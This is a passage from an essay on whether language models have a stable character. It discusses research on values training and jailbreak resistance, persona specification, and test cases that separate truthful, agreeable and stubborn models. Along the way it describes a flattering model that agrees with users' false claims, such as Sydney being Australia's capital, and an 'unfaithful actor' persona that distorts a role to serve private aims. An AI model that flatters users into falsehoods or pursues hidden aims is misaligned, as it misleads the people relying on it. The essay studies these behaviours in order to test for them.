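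The models trained on the comments from the beginning made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. But training on the comments only in the last stage was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. So having the right values and keeping to them under pressure may depend partly on different training. The researchers measured the choices by the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, and they didn't test whether a user's tone could change those choices.

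A list of traits also isn't enough to specify a character. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, gave a model the same description of a responsible professional on many tasks, which improved the results on some and made them worse on others. They conclude that a persona should consist of principles with conditions attached. For example, their professional asks a question when important information is missing and answers directly when it isn't.

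### Three test cases

A model might write casually to casual users and formally to formal ones, but tell both that rice left out overnight is unsafe. It has one character by every version of the definition, because the difference in manner follows a stable rule and the advice doesn't depend on who is asking. If it also gave casual users worse advice, we would have reason to suspect two personas or a change of values.

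The next model changes its factual claims to match the user's. It agrees with one person that Sydney is the capital of Australia and with another that Canberra is. We can't call it inconsistent merely because it changed its answer, since a truthful model should change its answer when it learns something. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction: their professional keeps its position under unsupported pressure and gives it up when stronger evidence appears. Comparing the two situations separates three kinds of model:

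| What the user does | Truthful model | Agreeable model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a false claim more forcefully | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Gives good evidence against the model's answer | Changes its answer | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |

All three could have stable profiles. The agreeable model may therefore have the stable character of a flatterer, even though it has no stable view about the capital of Australia. To count as a flatterer, it should side with the user. Suppose the user correctly names Canberra and pastes in a web page that names Sydney. A flatterer would agree with the user. A model that agrees with the web page is following whatever text influences it most, which is too indiscriminate to be a social trait. Sejnowski's mirror fits this case best of the three.

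In the final case, a user tells a model to play a cynic, and it declares that all charity is vanity. If something continues behind the role, there are two characters here. The cynic's opinions belong to the role, and the instruction to play the cynic is part of the situation. The same model can play a saint for the next user without being inconsistent, just as an actor can play different parts.

A user could test whether an underlying character persists by interrupting the game with a serious question, such as whether to donate to a particular hospital. If the model drops the role and gives the same advice as it would in an ordinary chat, its usual character is still there. If it stays cynical after the user has clearly ended the game, the cynic has replaced the Assistant in that conversation, and we should count only one character there. A third possibility is what Marks and colleagues call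 an unfaithful actor, who distorts the part to serve private aims, for example by having Hamlet call for higher pay for actors.

### Manner and values

A model with stable values can match a user's tone, but a model that flatters users might match it too. If truthful and flattering models are equally likely to do this, matching gives no evidence about which kind of model the user has.

Flatterers may be more likely than truthful models to match the user's tone, because the same training could produce both flattery and matching. Raters who enjoy agreement might also enjoy replies that sound like them. If 60% of flatterers and 40% of truthful models matched the user's tone closely, a close match would raise the probability that a model is a flatterer from 50% to 60%. Matching would then be weak evidence against truthfulness, but no study described here has measured whether flattery and matching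 are correlated across models.

A model's failure to match the user's tone isn't evidence of firm values, because a model that flatters users can still have a strong default style. To test a model's truthfulness, researchers need to put the same false claim into casual and formal messages, with and without pressure from the user, and record whether the model corrects it.
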